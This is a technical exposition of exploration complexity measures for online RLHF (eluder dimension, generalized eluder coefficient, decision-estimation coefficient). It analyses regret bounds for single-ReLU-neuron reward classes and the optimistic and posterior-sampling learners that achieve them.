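# Generalized Eluder Coefficients, Decision-Estimation Coefficients and Information Ratios for Neural Reward Classes

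## Exploration in RLHF and why one ReLU neuron defeats the eluder dimension

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially language models, using people's judgements of their output. People rate or compare responses, and developers fit a reward model, usually a neural network, to those judgements. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In online RLHF, the learner picks responses, receives human feedback on them, and updates before the next round. Because it gets feedback only on the responses it picks, a learner that always picks what looks best so far may never discover a better option. Trying everything would waste raters' time on bad responses. Exploration means trying responses whose value is still uncertain, and much of the theory of online RLHF concerns how much exploration a learner needs.

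The theory of exploration in RLHF bounds regret using a complexity measure of the set of candidate reward functions. The oldest such measure, and still the usual one, is the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy (2013) introduced in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*. In *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) say that existing regret guarantees in their setting typically depend on it. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) and *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) both state online bounds in terms of it, and *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists further uses, from imitation learning to multi-player games.

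The eluder dimension is small for rewards that are linear in the features of a response, but exponentially large for neural networks, even those with a single ReLU neuron. Newer measures include the generalized eluder coefficient, the decision-estimation coefficient and the information ratio of posterior sampling. Whether these stay small for neural rewards is an open question. A large eluder dimension doesn't settle it, because the eluder dimension only gives an upper bound on how hard exploration is, and that bound can be large even when the problem is easy.

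### Online RLHF as a bandit problem

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an option and observes only that option's payoff. Online RLHF takes this form if we fix a prompt and represent each possible response by a d-dimensional vector a of length at most 1, such as a rescaled embedding of its text. The responses then fill the unit ball. An unknown function f⋆ assigns each response its true reward, between 0 and 1. In round t, the learner picks a response a_t, and a rater returns a score equal to f⋆(a_t) plus zero-mean noise.

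In practice, raters more often choose between two responses than give numerical scores. We start with scores because they keep the mathematics simpler, and turn to comparisons later. Wang and colleagues treat both kinds of feedback and let a new prompt arrive in every round, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. A single prompt is enough here, since extra prompts cannot make the worst case easier.

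The yardstick is regret, the total reward lost over T rounds compared with always giving the best response a⋆:

Reg(T) = Σ [ f⋆(a⋆) − f⋆(a_t) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

Regret of order √T means that the average loss per round shrinks to zero. Regret proportional to T means that the learner never improves.

No learner can keep regret low without some assumption about f⋆. The standard assumption is realizability, meaning that f⋆ belongs to a known reward class F, such as all networks of one architecture with bounded weights. Realizability alone does not guarantee low regret, as an example in Foster and Rakhlin's *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows. The example has A responses and A candidate functions, where candidate i gives reward 1 to response i and 1/2 to every other response. The learner has to try the responses more or less one at a time,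 so its regret is at least of order min(A, T). Yet log|F|, which governs how much data ordinary supervised learning needs, is only log A. Russo and Van Roy give a continuous version, in which responses fill the interval from 0 to 1, only one unknown point gives a reward, and every algorithm has regret T. A useful bound therefore needs a second factor that measures how much a score for one response reveals about the others.

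Most algorithms with proven guarantees explore by optimism, also called the upper confidence bound (UCB) method. After each round, the learner keeps every candidate whose squared error on the scores so far is within β² = 8 log(|F|/δ) of the minimum. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true function is kept in every round. The learner then picks the response with the highest reward predicted by any remaining candidate. If the response is as good as predicted, the round adds no regret, and if it is worse, the score is evidence against the candidate that made the prediction.

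### The eluder dimension and its regret bound

How often can such a disappointment happen? The eluder dimension is a worst-case count. Fix a reward class F, a true function f⋆ in F and a scale ε > 0. Consider a sequence of responses a_1, …, a_m such that for every i some candidate f_i in F satisfies both

|f_i(a_i) − f⋆(a_i)| > ε, and

Σ (f_i(a_j) − f⋆(a_j))² ≤ ε², summed over the earlier responses j < i.

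The sum in the second condition is the in-sample error of f_i, its total squared difference from the truth on responses already tried. So for each response in the sequence, some candidate fits all the earlier responses but still errs by more than ε on this one. The eluder dimension Edim(F, ε) is the length of the longest such sequence, maximized over all true functions in F and all scales ε′ ≥ ε. The name comes from Russo and Van Roy, who picture an "eluder" presenting poorly understood options for as long as possible. Their definition compares two arbitrary candidates, whereas this one compares a candidate with the truth. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, note that the version above is never larger than the original, so a lower bound for it also holds for the original.

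Foster and Rakhlin prove that the optimistic learner described above has, with probability at least 1 − δ and up to a constant,

Reg(T) ≤ √( Edim(F, 1/√T) · T · log(|F|/δ) ).

The factor log|F| comes from estimation and also appears in supervised learning. For an infinite class, the logarithm of a covering number replaces it, where the covering number is the number of functions needed to approximate every member of F to a given accuracy. The eluder dimension accounts for exploration. The bound does not depend on the number of responses, which matters when there are infinitely many, as when the responses fill a ball.

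The proof bounds regret by counting the rounds in which the optimistic prediction is far from the true reward. As long as f⋆ remains among the candidates, the regret of a round is at most the gap between these two values at the chosen response. If the gap exceeds α, some candidate errs by more than α on the new response while its in-sample error is at most 4β². A counting lemma of Russo and Van Roy limits such rounds to at most (4β²/α² + 1) · Edim(F, α). The lemma sorts responses into blocks. If small error on an earlier block would rule out an error of size α at the new response, the candidate must have in-sample error of at least α² on that block, so there can be at most 4β²/α² such blocks. A block in which no response is constrained in this way by its predecessors cannot be longer than the eluder dimension, so too many rounds with gaps above α would require more blocks than this limit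 allows. The k-th largest gap is therefore at most of order β√(Edim/k), and summing over k from 1 to T gives a regret bound of order β√(Edim · T).

For linear rewards f_θ(a) = ⟨θ, a⟩, the error of a candidate θ at a is ⟨θ − θ⋆, a⟩. If this error is zero on some set of responses, it is zero on every linear combination of them, so the candidate can be wrong only on a response outside their span. In any sequence, at most d responses can lie outside the span of the earlier ones. Allowing small errors instead of requiring exact agreement adds a logarithmic factor, which makes the eluder dimension about d log(1/ε). Li and colleagues give a matching lower bound. With 200 features, the regret bound becomes informative after on the order of 200 · log|F| rounds, up to other logarithmic factors.

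The eluder dimension is also small for some classes that are far from linear. Li and colleagues consider the parity functions on d bits, each of which is the product of some subset of d inputs equal to +1 or −1. This class has eluder dimension at most d, but expressing it as a monotone function of linear features requires at least 2^(d/2) − 1 dimensions.

Applying an increasing nonlinear function to a linear reward raises the eluder dimension only modestly if the function's slope varies little. If the reward is σ(⟨θ, a⟩) and the slope of σ stays between μ > 0 and L, the eluder dimension grows by a factor of at most about (L/μ)². For the logistic function, that factor is 1.6 on inputs between −1 and 1, but about 30 million between −10 and 10, because the curve is almost flat at the ends. Some of the growth in this bound reflects real growth in the dimension. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues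 (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove that a closely related version of the measure grows exponentially with the permitted size of the weights in logistic models, although the constant in their exponent is 1/4300 and the growth appears only for very large weights in very many dimensions. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), relu(z) = max{z, 0}, has zero slope for all negative inputs, so μ = 0 and the upper bound is infinite.

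### Three classes with one neuron each

An infinite upper bound doesn't tell us whether the eluder dimension is large. We can settle this with three small reward classes, each with one unknown weight vector θ of length at most 1.

- The positive neuron with a bias has reward relu(⟨θ, a⟩ − 1/2). When θ has length 1, the reward is zero except within 60 degrees of one hidden direction.
- The positive neuron without a bias has reward relu(⟨θ, a⟩), which is zero on one half of the ball and linear on the other.
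- The negative neuron has reward 1 − relu(⟨θ, a⟩ + 1/4)/(5/4). It is flat at the maximum reward of 1 and slopes down beyond an edge, which makes it a concave function of the response. The division keeps it between 0 and 1.

All three constructions start from unit vectors v_1, …, v_N with pairwise inner products at most 1/2, so any two are at least 60 degrees apart. Greedy selection can produce at least e^(d/8) such vectors, because each one rules out only the directions within 60 degrees of it, which make up at most a fraction e^(−d/8) of the sphere. In the second and third classes, the v_i have d − 1 coordinates, and the extra coordinate comes first.

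| Class | Candidate θ_i | Response a_j | True θ | Candidate i on its own response | Truth on every response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with bias | v_i | v_j | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Positive, no bias | (−√(1/3), √(2/3) v_i) | (√(1/3), √(2/3) v_j) | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Negative | (−1, v_i)/√2 | (1, v_j)/√2 | (−1, 0) | 0.8 | 1 |

With a bias, candidate i gives response j the reward relu(⟨v_i, v_j⟩ − 1/2). This is 1/2 when i = j, and zero otherwise because the inner product of two different vectors never exceeds 1/2.

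Without a bias, the inner product of θ_i and a_j is −1/3 + (2/3)⟨v_i, v_j⟩, which equals 1/3 when i = j and is at most 0 otherwise. The spare coordinate supplies the constant −1/3 that a bias would otherwise provide.

For the negative neuron the inner product is (−1 + ⟨v_i, v_j⟩)/2. When i = j, the inner product is 0 and the reward is 1 − (1/4)/(5/4) = 0.8. When i ≠ j, it is at most −1/4, so the ReLU returns zero and the reward is 1. The true parameter (−1, 0) has inner product −1/√2 with every response in the list, so the true reward is 1 for all of them.

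In every class, candidate i agrees with the truth on all responses except its own, where it is off by 1/2, 1/3 or 0.2, depending on the class. Its in-sample error is therefore zero, and the whole list is an eluder sequence at any scale below that error. For d = 200, the list has at least e^25 (about 7 × 10^10) entries in the first class and about 6 × 10^10 in the other two. A class that contains all these candidates has log|F| of at least about 25. The regret bound for the first class therefore stays above T, the worst possible regret, until nearly two trillion rounds of human feedback.

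The first of these constructions follows Li and colleagues, who let the bias vary with the scale and obtain a lower bound of (R/4ε)^(d/2), where R limits the combined size of the weights and bias. This bound is exponential in d, even though d + 1 numbers describe any function in the class. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Yang and Ma, 2022) independently reaches an exponential bound of order ε^(−(d−1)), with roughly double the exponent. Its argument spaces the unit vectors ε apart, but two candidates stop interfering only at a distance of √(2ε), which suggests the smaller exponent. Foster and Rakhlin state the exponential growth for a ReLU of either sign.

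### Finite, polynomial and learnable

A claim that a measure is "bounded" for neural networks can mean very little, because the bound may be enormous. All three classes have bounded weights and responses, and their eluder dimension is finite at any fixed scale ε. Suppose we cover the ball with cells of diameter ε/4. The rewards are 1-Lipschitz, so a candidate that errs by more than ε at one point of a cell errs by more than ε/2 everywhere in it. Four earlier responses in the same cell would push its in-sample error above 4 · (ε/2)² = ε², which the definition forbids. Each cell therefore holds at most four responses from the sequence, and (1 + 16/ε)^d cells cover the ball, so the eluder dimension is at most 4(1 + 16/ε)^d. For ε = 0.1 and d = 200, this bound is about 10^442.

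The same kind of covering argument shows that other reasonable measures are finite too. Finiteness is therefore a weak requirement, and the more useful one is that a measure grow at most polynomially in d. Dong and colleagues state their result in these terms, saying that one-layer networks lack a "polynomially-bounded" eluder dimension. In what follows, a measure is small for a neural reward class if it is polynomially bounded in d.

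An exponentially large eluder dimension means something different in each of the three classes. For the positive neuron with a bias, it reflects real difficulty, because every algorithm needs exponentially many rounds in the worst case. A single response can distinguish from zero only the candidates whose hidden direction lies within 60 degrees of it. Such directions make up a fraction e^(−d/8) of all directions, so the learner can do no better than keep guessing.

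The other two classes are learnable. When the neuron has no bias, the learner can try a response a and then its opposite −a. The difference between the two rewards is exactly ⟨θ, a⟩, so two trials reveal what one trial would in a linear problem. The negative neuron is concave, so it has no local maxima that aren't global, and hill climbing works from any starting point. The eluder sequences in these classes are long only because they omit informative responses. The response (−1, 0, …, 0) would rule out every wrong candidate in the second sequence at once, because each assigns it a reward of about 0.58 and the true reward is 0. In the third sequence, every wrong candidate assigns the same response a reward of about 0.23, and the true reward is again 0. A learner can try this response, but the eluder dimension is determined by the worst-case sequence, which omits it.

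In the negative neuron's sequence, every response earns the maximum reward of 1, and each wrong candidate predicts a lower reward for its corresponding response. A learner could therefore try every response in the sequence, with a chance to correct some candidate at each step, and incur no regret.

Part of the problem is optimism itself, which a sharper analysis of the same algorithm would not fix. Dong and colleagues study rewards of the form ⟨θ_1, a⟩/64 + α · relu(⟨θ_2, a⟩ − 31/32), with α between 0 and 1, and suppose that the true α is 0, so the reward is linear. The linear part can contribute at most 1/64, but a bump in some untested direction could yield 1/32, so the optimistic learner keeps testing directions for the bump. Each failure rules out an exponentially small share of them, so the learner needs exponentially many rounds to settle on a linear function. A learner that fitted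 the linear part and stopped would do far better here, though it would miss the bump when one exists.

Another response is to change the objective. Wang and colleagues score the learner on reward minus a penalty for straying from a reference policy, as much RLHF practice does, and prove a regret bound of order η e^(2η) · log T · log(|F|T/δ) that does not contain the eluder dimension. But η rises as the penalty weakens, and at η = 12.5 the factor e^(2η) is again e^25, so the bound is of little use for the unpenalized regret defined above.

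These three classes can test any proposed replacement for the eluder dimension, which is exponential for all of them even though only two are learnable. A measure suited to neural rewards should be polynomial in d for the positive neuron without a bias and for the negative neuron. It has to be exponential for the positive neuron with a bias, because a small value there would imply a regret bound that no algorithm can achieve.

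## The generalized eluder coefficient of ReLU rewards

The long eluder sequences for the two learnable classes consist of errors that an optimistic learner would never act on. In the negative neuron's sequence, every wrong candidate predicts too low a reward, and an optimistic learner acts only on high predictions. In the sequence for the positive neuron without a bias, each wrong candidate predicts too high a reward, but not for the response it ranks highest, so a learner acting on that candidate would have tried a different response. *GEC* (Zhong, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) introduced the generalized eluder coefficient (GEC), which leaves out both kinds of error.

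### Definition and regret bounds

The general definition covers problems in which each round has H steps, such as a game with H moves. It doesn't specify how to measure a candidate's misfit to the data or how the learner collects data once it has chosen a candidate. Online RLHF, treated as a bandit problem, has H = 1 because the whole response counts as one action. The natural choices are then to measure misfit by squared error and to collect data using the response that is best under the candidate.

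With these choices, the GEC at scale ε is the smallest number G ≥ 0 such that every sequence of candidates f_1, …, f_T in F satisfies

Σ_t [ f_t(a_t) − f⋆(a_t) ] ≤ √( G · Σ_t Σ_{s<t} (f_t(a_s) − f⋆(a_s))² ) + 2√(GT) + εT,

where a_t is the best response according to f_t.

The left-hand side is the total amount by which the candidates overestimate their own best responses. The double sum adds up each candidate's in-sample error on the responses tried before it. The term 2√(GT), which Zhong and colleagues call the burn-in cost, allows for candidates that are wrong early on, when there is little data to rule them out. The last term allows an error of ε in every round, which adds only √T in total when ε = 1/√T. If G is small, the total overestimate can be large only if the candidates also fit the earlier data badly.

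This definition differs from the eluder dimension in two ways. The error on the left is signed, so a candidate that underestimates a response's reward lowers the sum instead of raising it. Each candidate's error also counts only at the response to which that candidate assigns the highest reward, whereas an eluder sequence can pair any candidate with any response.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the left-hand side is at most T, and 2√(GT) reaches T at G = T/4. The GEC of every reward class is therefore at most T/4. As with the eluder dimension, knowing only that it is finite is of little use, and it is informative only when it is much smaller than T.

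The regret bound for an optimistic learner follows almost at once. Let f_t be the remaining candidate that makes the highest prediction, and a_t the response for which it makes it. With high probability f⋆ is still among the candidates, so f_t(a_t) ≥ f⋆(a⋆), and the in-sample error of f_t is at most 4β². Therefore

Reg(T) = Σ_t [ f⋆(a⋆) − f⋆(a_t) ]

≤ Σ_t [ f_t(a_t) − f⋆(a_t) ]

≤ √(G · T · 4β²) + 2√(GT) + εT = 2(β + 1)√(GT) + εT.

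This has the same form as the eluder bound, with G in place of Edim. The proof doesn't need the counting lemma because the definition of the GEC assumes the inequality that the lemma proved. An optimistic learner also doesn't need an explicit set of remaining candidates. *Maximize to Explore* (2023) describes a learner that picks the candidate that maximizes predicted reward minus a multiple of its squared error on past data, so each round is a single optimization problem.

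Posterior sampling needs a different argument, because a randomly drawn candidate may promise less than the true optimum, and then the first inequality above fails. Zhong and colleagues restore some optimism by changing the distribution from which the learner draws. In the one-step case, after scores r_1, …, r_{t−1}, it is

p_t(f) ∝ p_0(f) · exp( λ · max_a f(a) − c · Σ_{s<t} (f(a_s) − r_s)² ).

Here p_0 is the prior, and c and λ are tuning parameters. The λ term gives extra weight to candidates that predict high rewards, an idea from feel-good Thompson sampling. For a finite class, the expected regret is then of order √(G · HT · log|F|).

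An earlier analysis by Dann, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why the extra weight helps. The regret of one round can be written as

[ f_t(a_t) − f⋆(a_t) ] − [ f_t(a_t) − f⋆(a⋆) ],

which is the overrating minus the optimism of the draw. A complexity measure much like the GEC controls the overrating, and λ keeps the optimism from falling too low. If K is the value of that measure, total regret is at most of order λK + T log|F|/λ, and λ = √(T log|F|/K) balances the two terms at √(KT log|F|). Dann and colleagues know of no provably efficient way to draw from this distribution, so the result concerns the amount of feedback and not the computing time.

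### Why the older measures give no useful bound

The measure of Dann and colleagues is the online decoupling coefficient. In the one-step case it is the smallest K such that every sequence of candidates satisfies

Σ_t [ f_t(a_t) − f⋆(a_t) ] ≤ μ · Σ_t Σ_{s<t} (f_t(a_s) − f⋆(a_s))² + K/(4μ)

for a given μ > 0. If the double sum equals S, the best choice of μ is √(K/(4S)), which makes the right-hand side √(KS), the leading term in the definition of the GEC. The two measures are therefore nearly the same for bandits, and both use signed errors on best responses. Zhong and colleagues removed the parameter μ and allowed other measures of misfit and other ways of collecting data, which extends the idea to problems where the learner sees only part of the current state.

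Both papers show that their coefficient is small by bounding it with older measures. The best known is the Bellman eluder dimension, an eluder dimension for problems with several steps. It uses a candidate's errors in the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to its immediate reward and the value of what follows. In a bilinear class, these errors are inner products of two vectors, one for the candidate and one for the policy that collects the data, and the information gain acts as the effective dimension. Witness rank is a similar measure for learners that model how the environment changes. Zhong and colleagues prove the following upper bounds on the GEC.

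| Older measure | Learner follows the candidate's policy | Learner takes a random one of A actions at one step |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman eluder dimension D | 2DH · log T | 2DAH · log T |
| Bilinear class with information gain γ_T | 2γ_T | 2Aγ_T |
| Witness rank D, with a constant κ ≤ 1 | 4DH · log(1 + T/(εκ²))/κ² | 4DAH · log(1 + T/(εκ²))/κ² |

For generalized linear rewards, Dann and colleagues bound their coefficient by 2dH(1 + log(2HT)) times the squared ratio of the largest slope to the smallest. This bound is infinite for a ReLU because its smallest slope is zero.

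The Bellman eluder dimension is also exponential in d for all three one-neuron classes. With one step, it is the ordinary eluder dimension restricted to sequences in which each response is the best response of some candidate. Every unit vector a meets this condition in all three classes. It is the best response for θ = a when the neuron is positive, and for θ = −a when the neuron is negative, provided we break ties in favour of −θ. The three eluder sequences use only unit vectors as responses, so they remain valid. The restriction has no effect because the candidate whose best response is a can be different from the candidate that has the error at a.

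This affects existing guarantees. *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) gives a regret bound of order H√(DTβ), where D is a Bellman eluder dimension and β, in that paper, is the logarithm of a bracketing number (a relative of the covering number). The bound is therefore exponential for a single ReLU neuron. *Variance-Aware Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (2025) starts from signed errors but discards the sign when it bounds them through a generalized eluder dimension. We have to compute the GEC directly to find out whether it is small.

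### The positive neuron with a bias

For the positive neuron with a bias, neither change to the definition helps. When the true reward is zero, each of the N ≥ e^(d/8) candidates from its eluder sequence ranks its own response in the sequence highest and overestimates that response's reward by 1/2, but gives the correct reward for all the others.

For any T up to N, the left-hand side of the definition is therefore T/2, and the double sum is zero. What remains is

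T/2 ≤ 2√(GT) + εT.

If ε is at most 1/4, then T/4 ≤ 2√(GT), so G ≥ T/64. This is within a factor of 16 of the trivial upper bound T/4. For d = 200 and T = e^25, the GEC is at least about 10⁹.

Each candidate here wrongly predicts a high reward for one untested response, and nothing the learner has seen contradicts the prediction. This kind of error makes an optimistic learner lose reward.

### The negative neuron

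The GEC of the negative neuron is polynomial in d because of the sign of the error. The bounds below are direct calculations, not published theorems. The reward is 1 − (4/5) · relu(⟨θ, a⟩ + 1/4), where θ⋆ is the true parameter and θ_t is the parameter of f_t, and we assume ε ≤ 1.

If f_t overrates a_t by more than ε in some round, then the true reward is below 1 − ε, because no candidate predicts more than 1. The true neuron is therefore active at a_t, meaning that its input is positive, so its ReLU equals its input. The candidate's ReLU is at least its input, so the overrating is at most (4/5)⟨θ⋆ − θ_t, a_t⟩, which is linear in θ_t.

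Now let a_s be a response from an earlier round of this kind. If the candidate's neuron is active at a_s, its error there has absolute value exactly (4/5)|⟨θ⋆ − θ_t, a_s⟩|. If its neuron is inactive, it predicts 1, and since the true reward is below 1 − ε it errs by more than ε. The linear expression is never larger than 8/5. In both cases,

(4/5) · |⟨θ⋆ − θ_t, a_s⟩| ≤ (2/ε) · |f_t(a_s) − f⋆(a_s)|.

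So on these rounds small in-sample error implies small linear error, at the price of a factor 2/ε.

The rest is the standard potential argument for linear rewards. Let w_t = (4/5)(θ⋆ − θ_t), and let Λ_t be the identity matrix plus the sum of a_s a_sᵀ over the earlier rounds with overrating above ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

⟨w_t, a_t⟩ ≤ √(w_tᵀ Λ_t w_t) · √(a_tᵀ Λ_t⁻¹ a_t).

The quantity under the first root is at most 3 plus 4/ε² times the in-sample error of f_t. The quantity under the second root measures how new the direction a_t is. Its sum over all these rounds is at most 2d · log(1 + T/d), because each new direction enlarges the determinant of Λ_t, which cannot exceed (1 + T/d)^d. A second use of Cauchy–Schwarz, this time across rounds, bounds the total overrating in these rounds by

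√( (8d/ε²) · log(1 + T/d) · Σ_t Σ_{s<t} (f_t(a_s) − f⋆(a_s))² ) + √( 6dT · log(1 + T/d) ).

The remaining rounds add at most εT. The second root is smaller than the burn-in cost, so the definition holds with

G = 8d · log(1 + T/d)/ε².

For this class, β² is of order d log T, because each candidate has d parameters. The regret bound is of order d log T · √T/ε + εT. Choosing ε = √(d log T)/T^(1/4) gives a bound of order √(d log T) · T^(3/4), which is polynomial in d. At d = 200, ignoring constants, this bound falls below T after about ten million rounds, while the eluder bound does so only after more than a trillion.

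The factor 1/ε², and with it the exponent 3/4, comes from a loose step that allows for a candidate whose neuron is inactive on many earlier responses where the true neuron is active. Such a candidate would soon build up a large in-sample error. To use this, we form blocks like those in the counting lemma for the eluder dimension. For the rounds in which the overrating lies between α and 2α, we put each response in the first block on which its candidate's total squared error is at most α². The true reward of every response in the block is below 1 − α, so an inactive neuron, which predicts 1, would err by more than α. The candidate's neuron must therefore be active on the whole block, and its errors there are exactly linear. The length of a block is then at most that of an eluder sequence for linear rewards, which is of order d log(1/α).

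If a response passes over b blocks, its candidate has in-sample error E of at least bα², so the candidate overrates the response by at most 2√(E/b). Summing over the rounds by Cauchy–Schwarz gives a factor log T, because the terms 1/b add up to at most the block length times (1 + log T). Summing over α = 1/2, 1/4, … down to ε gives another factor log(1/ε). The GEC is therefore at most of order d · log T · log²(1/ε). With ε = 1/√T, the optimistic learner's regret is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, about the same as for linear rewards.

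The sign of the error is enough for both calculations, which don't use the fact that a_t is the best response according to f_t. The bound holds for any set of responses in the ball.

After giving the exponential eluder bound for a single ReLU, Foster and Rakhlin remark that one can do better on this class but that "this requires changing the algorithm". They then use a different algorithm to obtain regret of order √(poly(d) · T) for rewards of the form 1 − relu(⟨θ, a⟩). The calculation above also applies to these rewards, with only the constants changed. It shows that the ordinary optimistic learner already has polynomial regret on them, so only the analysis has to change, not the algorithm.

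Published bounds for this class concern other learners. If we treat one minus the reward as a loss, the negative neuron becomes a convex ridge function, which is a convex function of a single projection ⟨θ, a⟩. *Minimax Regret for Bandit Convex Optimisation of Ridge Functions* (Lattimore, 2021) lets an adversary change the convex function in every round while the hidden direction stays fixed. *Thompson Sampling for Non-Monotone Convex Ridge Bandits* (Li, 2026) reports that the best achievable regret in that setting is still at most of order d√T · log T, but the proof uses minimax duality and does not analyse an optimistic learner. Li studies plain posterior sampling, which gives no extra weight to models that predict a high maximum reward, and proves that its regret, averaged over any prior on convex ridge losses, is at most of order d^4.5 · √T up to logarithmic factors. For increasing losses,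 which include the negative neuron, Li cites an earlier bound of order d^2.5 · √T by Bakhtiari, Lattimore and Szepesvári. The optimistic bound depends less on d, but its learner has an easier task because it knows the shape of the function and has to find only the direction.

### The positive neuron without a bias

For the positive neuron without a bias, it helps that the GEC tests each candidate θ on its own best response, θ/‖θ‖. The sign of the error does not help here, because the candidates in this neuron's eluder sequence overestimate the reward.

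Suppose first that the true reward is zero everywhere. A candidate with parameter θ_t overrates its best response by ‖θ_t‖, and its error on an earlier response a_s is relu(⟨θ_t, a_s⟩). Its in-sample error is zero only if θ_t has a non-positive inner product with every earlier response. Each earlier response points in the direction of an earlier candidate, so the candidates with zero in-sample error have pairwise non-positive inner products. A d-dimensional space contains at most 2d nonzero vectors with this property, for example the coordinate directions and their opposites. So at most 2d candidates can overrate without any in-sample error. For d = 200 this bound is 400, while the eluder sequence has 6 × 10¹⁰ responses.

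This count is only an illustration, because a full bound on the GEC must also cover small nonzero errors and other true functions. A similar argument gives a full bound, but with a higher power of d. It starts from the fact that for any n unit vectors, the average of relu(⟨a_s, a_t⟩) over all pairs, including each vector paired with itself, is at least 1/(2d). The inner products sum to ‖Σ a_t‖² ≥ 0, so their positive parts make up at least half of the total absolute value. The absolute values are at least as large as the squares, which average at least 1/d.

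Now take n candidates that each overrate by between α and 2α, again with a true reward of zero. Their errors on one another's best responses average at least α/(2d), so when n is much larger than d², their total squared in-sample error is at least about n²α²/(8d²). Since their total overrating is at most 2αn, G of order d² is enough, with another factor of log(1/ε) to cover all sizes of α.

Other true functions require us to split the rounds according to the true reward of a_t:

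- If the true reward is at most α/(4d), it is too small to cancel the errors just described, and the same count works with larger constants.
- If it is above α/(4d), the block argument for the negative neuron applies with α/(4d) as the threshold. An inactive neuron would predict 0 and err by more than the threshold, so the candidate's neuron must be active throughout the block.

The lower threshold in the second case multiplies the bound by a factor of order d². Up to logarithmic factors, the GEC is then at most of order d³ and the optimistic learner's regret is at most of order d²√T.

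Unlike the bound for the negative neuron, this one depends on the responses filling the ball. If every response has the same first coordinate, √(1/3), as would happen if an embedding included a constant feature, that coordinate acts as a bias. The candidates from the eluder sequence then rank their own responses in that sequence highest, so their errors count. The GEC is again exponential in d, and in this case so is the actual difficulty of the problem.

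## The decision-estimation coefficient of ReLU rewards

The GEC describes only learners that always try the response some candidate ranks highest. Another learner might do better by trying a response it knows to be poor, because its score reveals a lot about the other responses. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) introduced the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), which allows for every way of choosing responses and therefore bounds regret from below as well as from above.

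### A game between regret and information

The DEC is the value of a game that lasts one round. The learner starts with a guess f̂ of the reward function, known as the reference, and picks a probability distribution p over responses. An opponent who has seen p then picks the true reward function f from F. The learner loses its expected regret but gets credit for information, which is the squared difference between f and f̂ at the responses it tries, priced at γ > 0:

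dec_γ(F, f̂) = min over p, max over f in F, of E_{a∼p} [ f(a_f) − f(a) − γ · (f(a) − f̂(a))² ].

Here a_f is the best response under f, and dec_γ(F) is the largest value of the game over all references.

The opponent looks for a function that agrees with the reference on the responses the learner is likely to choose, but gives a much higher reward to some other response. The DEC is small if the learner can spread its choices so that F contains no such function. It falls as γ rises, and how fast it falls determines the regret. For linear rewards the DEC is at most d/(4γ), and for A unrelated responses it is at most of order A/γ.

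The general form of the DEC replaces the squared difference with the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of feedback that f and f̂ imply for response a. For distributions P and Q over outcomes x, this distance is Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))². If scores have Gaussian noise of variance 1 and their means differ by δ ≤ 1, the distance is close to δ²/4, so the two forms of the DEC agree up to constants. They can differ more when feedback carries information beyond its mean. Foster and colleagues give an example in which the low-order digits of the best response's score encode that response's index, so one observation identifies it. The Hellinger distance captures this information, but squared error does not. For scores between 0 and 1, the Hellinger form of the DEC never exceeds the squared-error form, so squared error suffices for upper bounds.

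### The Estimation-to-Decisions algorithm

The game leads directly to an algorithm, Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D). In each round t, the learner does the following:

1. It fits a reference f̂_t to all the scores so far, using an online regression method.
2. It solves the game for this reference and the chosen γ, which gives a distribution p_t.
3. It draws a response a_t from p_t, collects the score and adds it to the data.

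The regret bound takes only a few lines to prove. Let err_t be the expected squared difference between f̂_t and f⋆ when the response comes from p_t, and let Est be the sum of err_t over all rounds. If we subtract γ · err_t from the expected regret of round t and add it back, we get

E_{a∼p_t} [ f⋆(a⋆) − f⋆(a) − γ · (f⋆(a) − f̂_t(a))² ] + γ · err_t.

By realizability, f⋆ is one of the functions the opponent could have picked, so the first term is at most the worst case over F. Since p_t solves the game, this worst case is dec_γ(F, f̂_t). Summing over rounds gives

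Reg(T) ≤ dec_γ(F) · T + γ · Est.

The remaining problem is pure prediction, where the learner forecasts scores one at a time for responses that something else selects. For a finite class, the learner can forecast with a weighted average of the candidates, with each candidate's weight shrinking exponentially in its squared error so far. This keeps Est to order log|F|, or about d log T for a class with d parameters. The average is usually not in F, so we need to bound the DEC for references that are averages of candidates.

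If the DEC is at most D/γ, choosing γ = √(DT/Est) gives a regret bound of 2√(D · T · Est). This bound has the same form as the eluder and GEC bounds, with D as the measure of exploration. For linear rewards, it is of order d√T up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate.

The learner doesn't need to solve the game exactly, which may be hard. The proof works for any p_t that limits the opponent to a value of at most g, with g in place of the DEC. An explicit distribution with a small enough g therefore gives both a bound on the DEC and an algorithm.

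The GEC and the DEC both compare regret with squared error, but the GEC uses a candidate's error on responses already tried, while the DEC uses the error on the response the learner is about to draw. Foster and colleagues remark that optimistic methods, which explore according to past error, do not appear sufficient to bound the DEC.

### Why the DEC limits every algorithm

Take any algorithm at all and suppose that the true reward function is the reference f̂. Let p̄ be the distribution of its responses, averaged over the T rounds. Since p̄ is one of the distributions the learner could have picked in the game, it can't beat the optimum. Some f in F therefore satisfies

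E_{a∼p̄} [ f(a_f) − f(a) ] ≥ dec_γ(F, f̂) + γ · (expected squared Hellinger distance between f and f̂ under p̄).

Now suppose that f is the true function instead. The algorithm can do better than the left-hand side only if it can distinguish f from f̂ using its feedback. Foster and colleagues show that this improvement is at most about γ times the expected Hellinger distance, which the last term already accounts for. This leaves an average regret of order dec_γ(F, f̂) per round.

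The step requires the best reward under f to exceed the best reward under f̂ by no more than about γ/T, and it works only while regret stays below γ. If F_near is the set of functions that meet the first condition, then for every algorithm there is a true function for which, up to logarithmic factors and with moderate probability,

Reg(T) ≥ min{ dec_γ(F_near, f̂) · T, γ },

for any reference f̂ in F and any γ of order √T or more.

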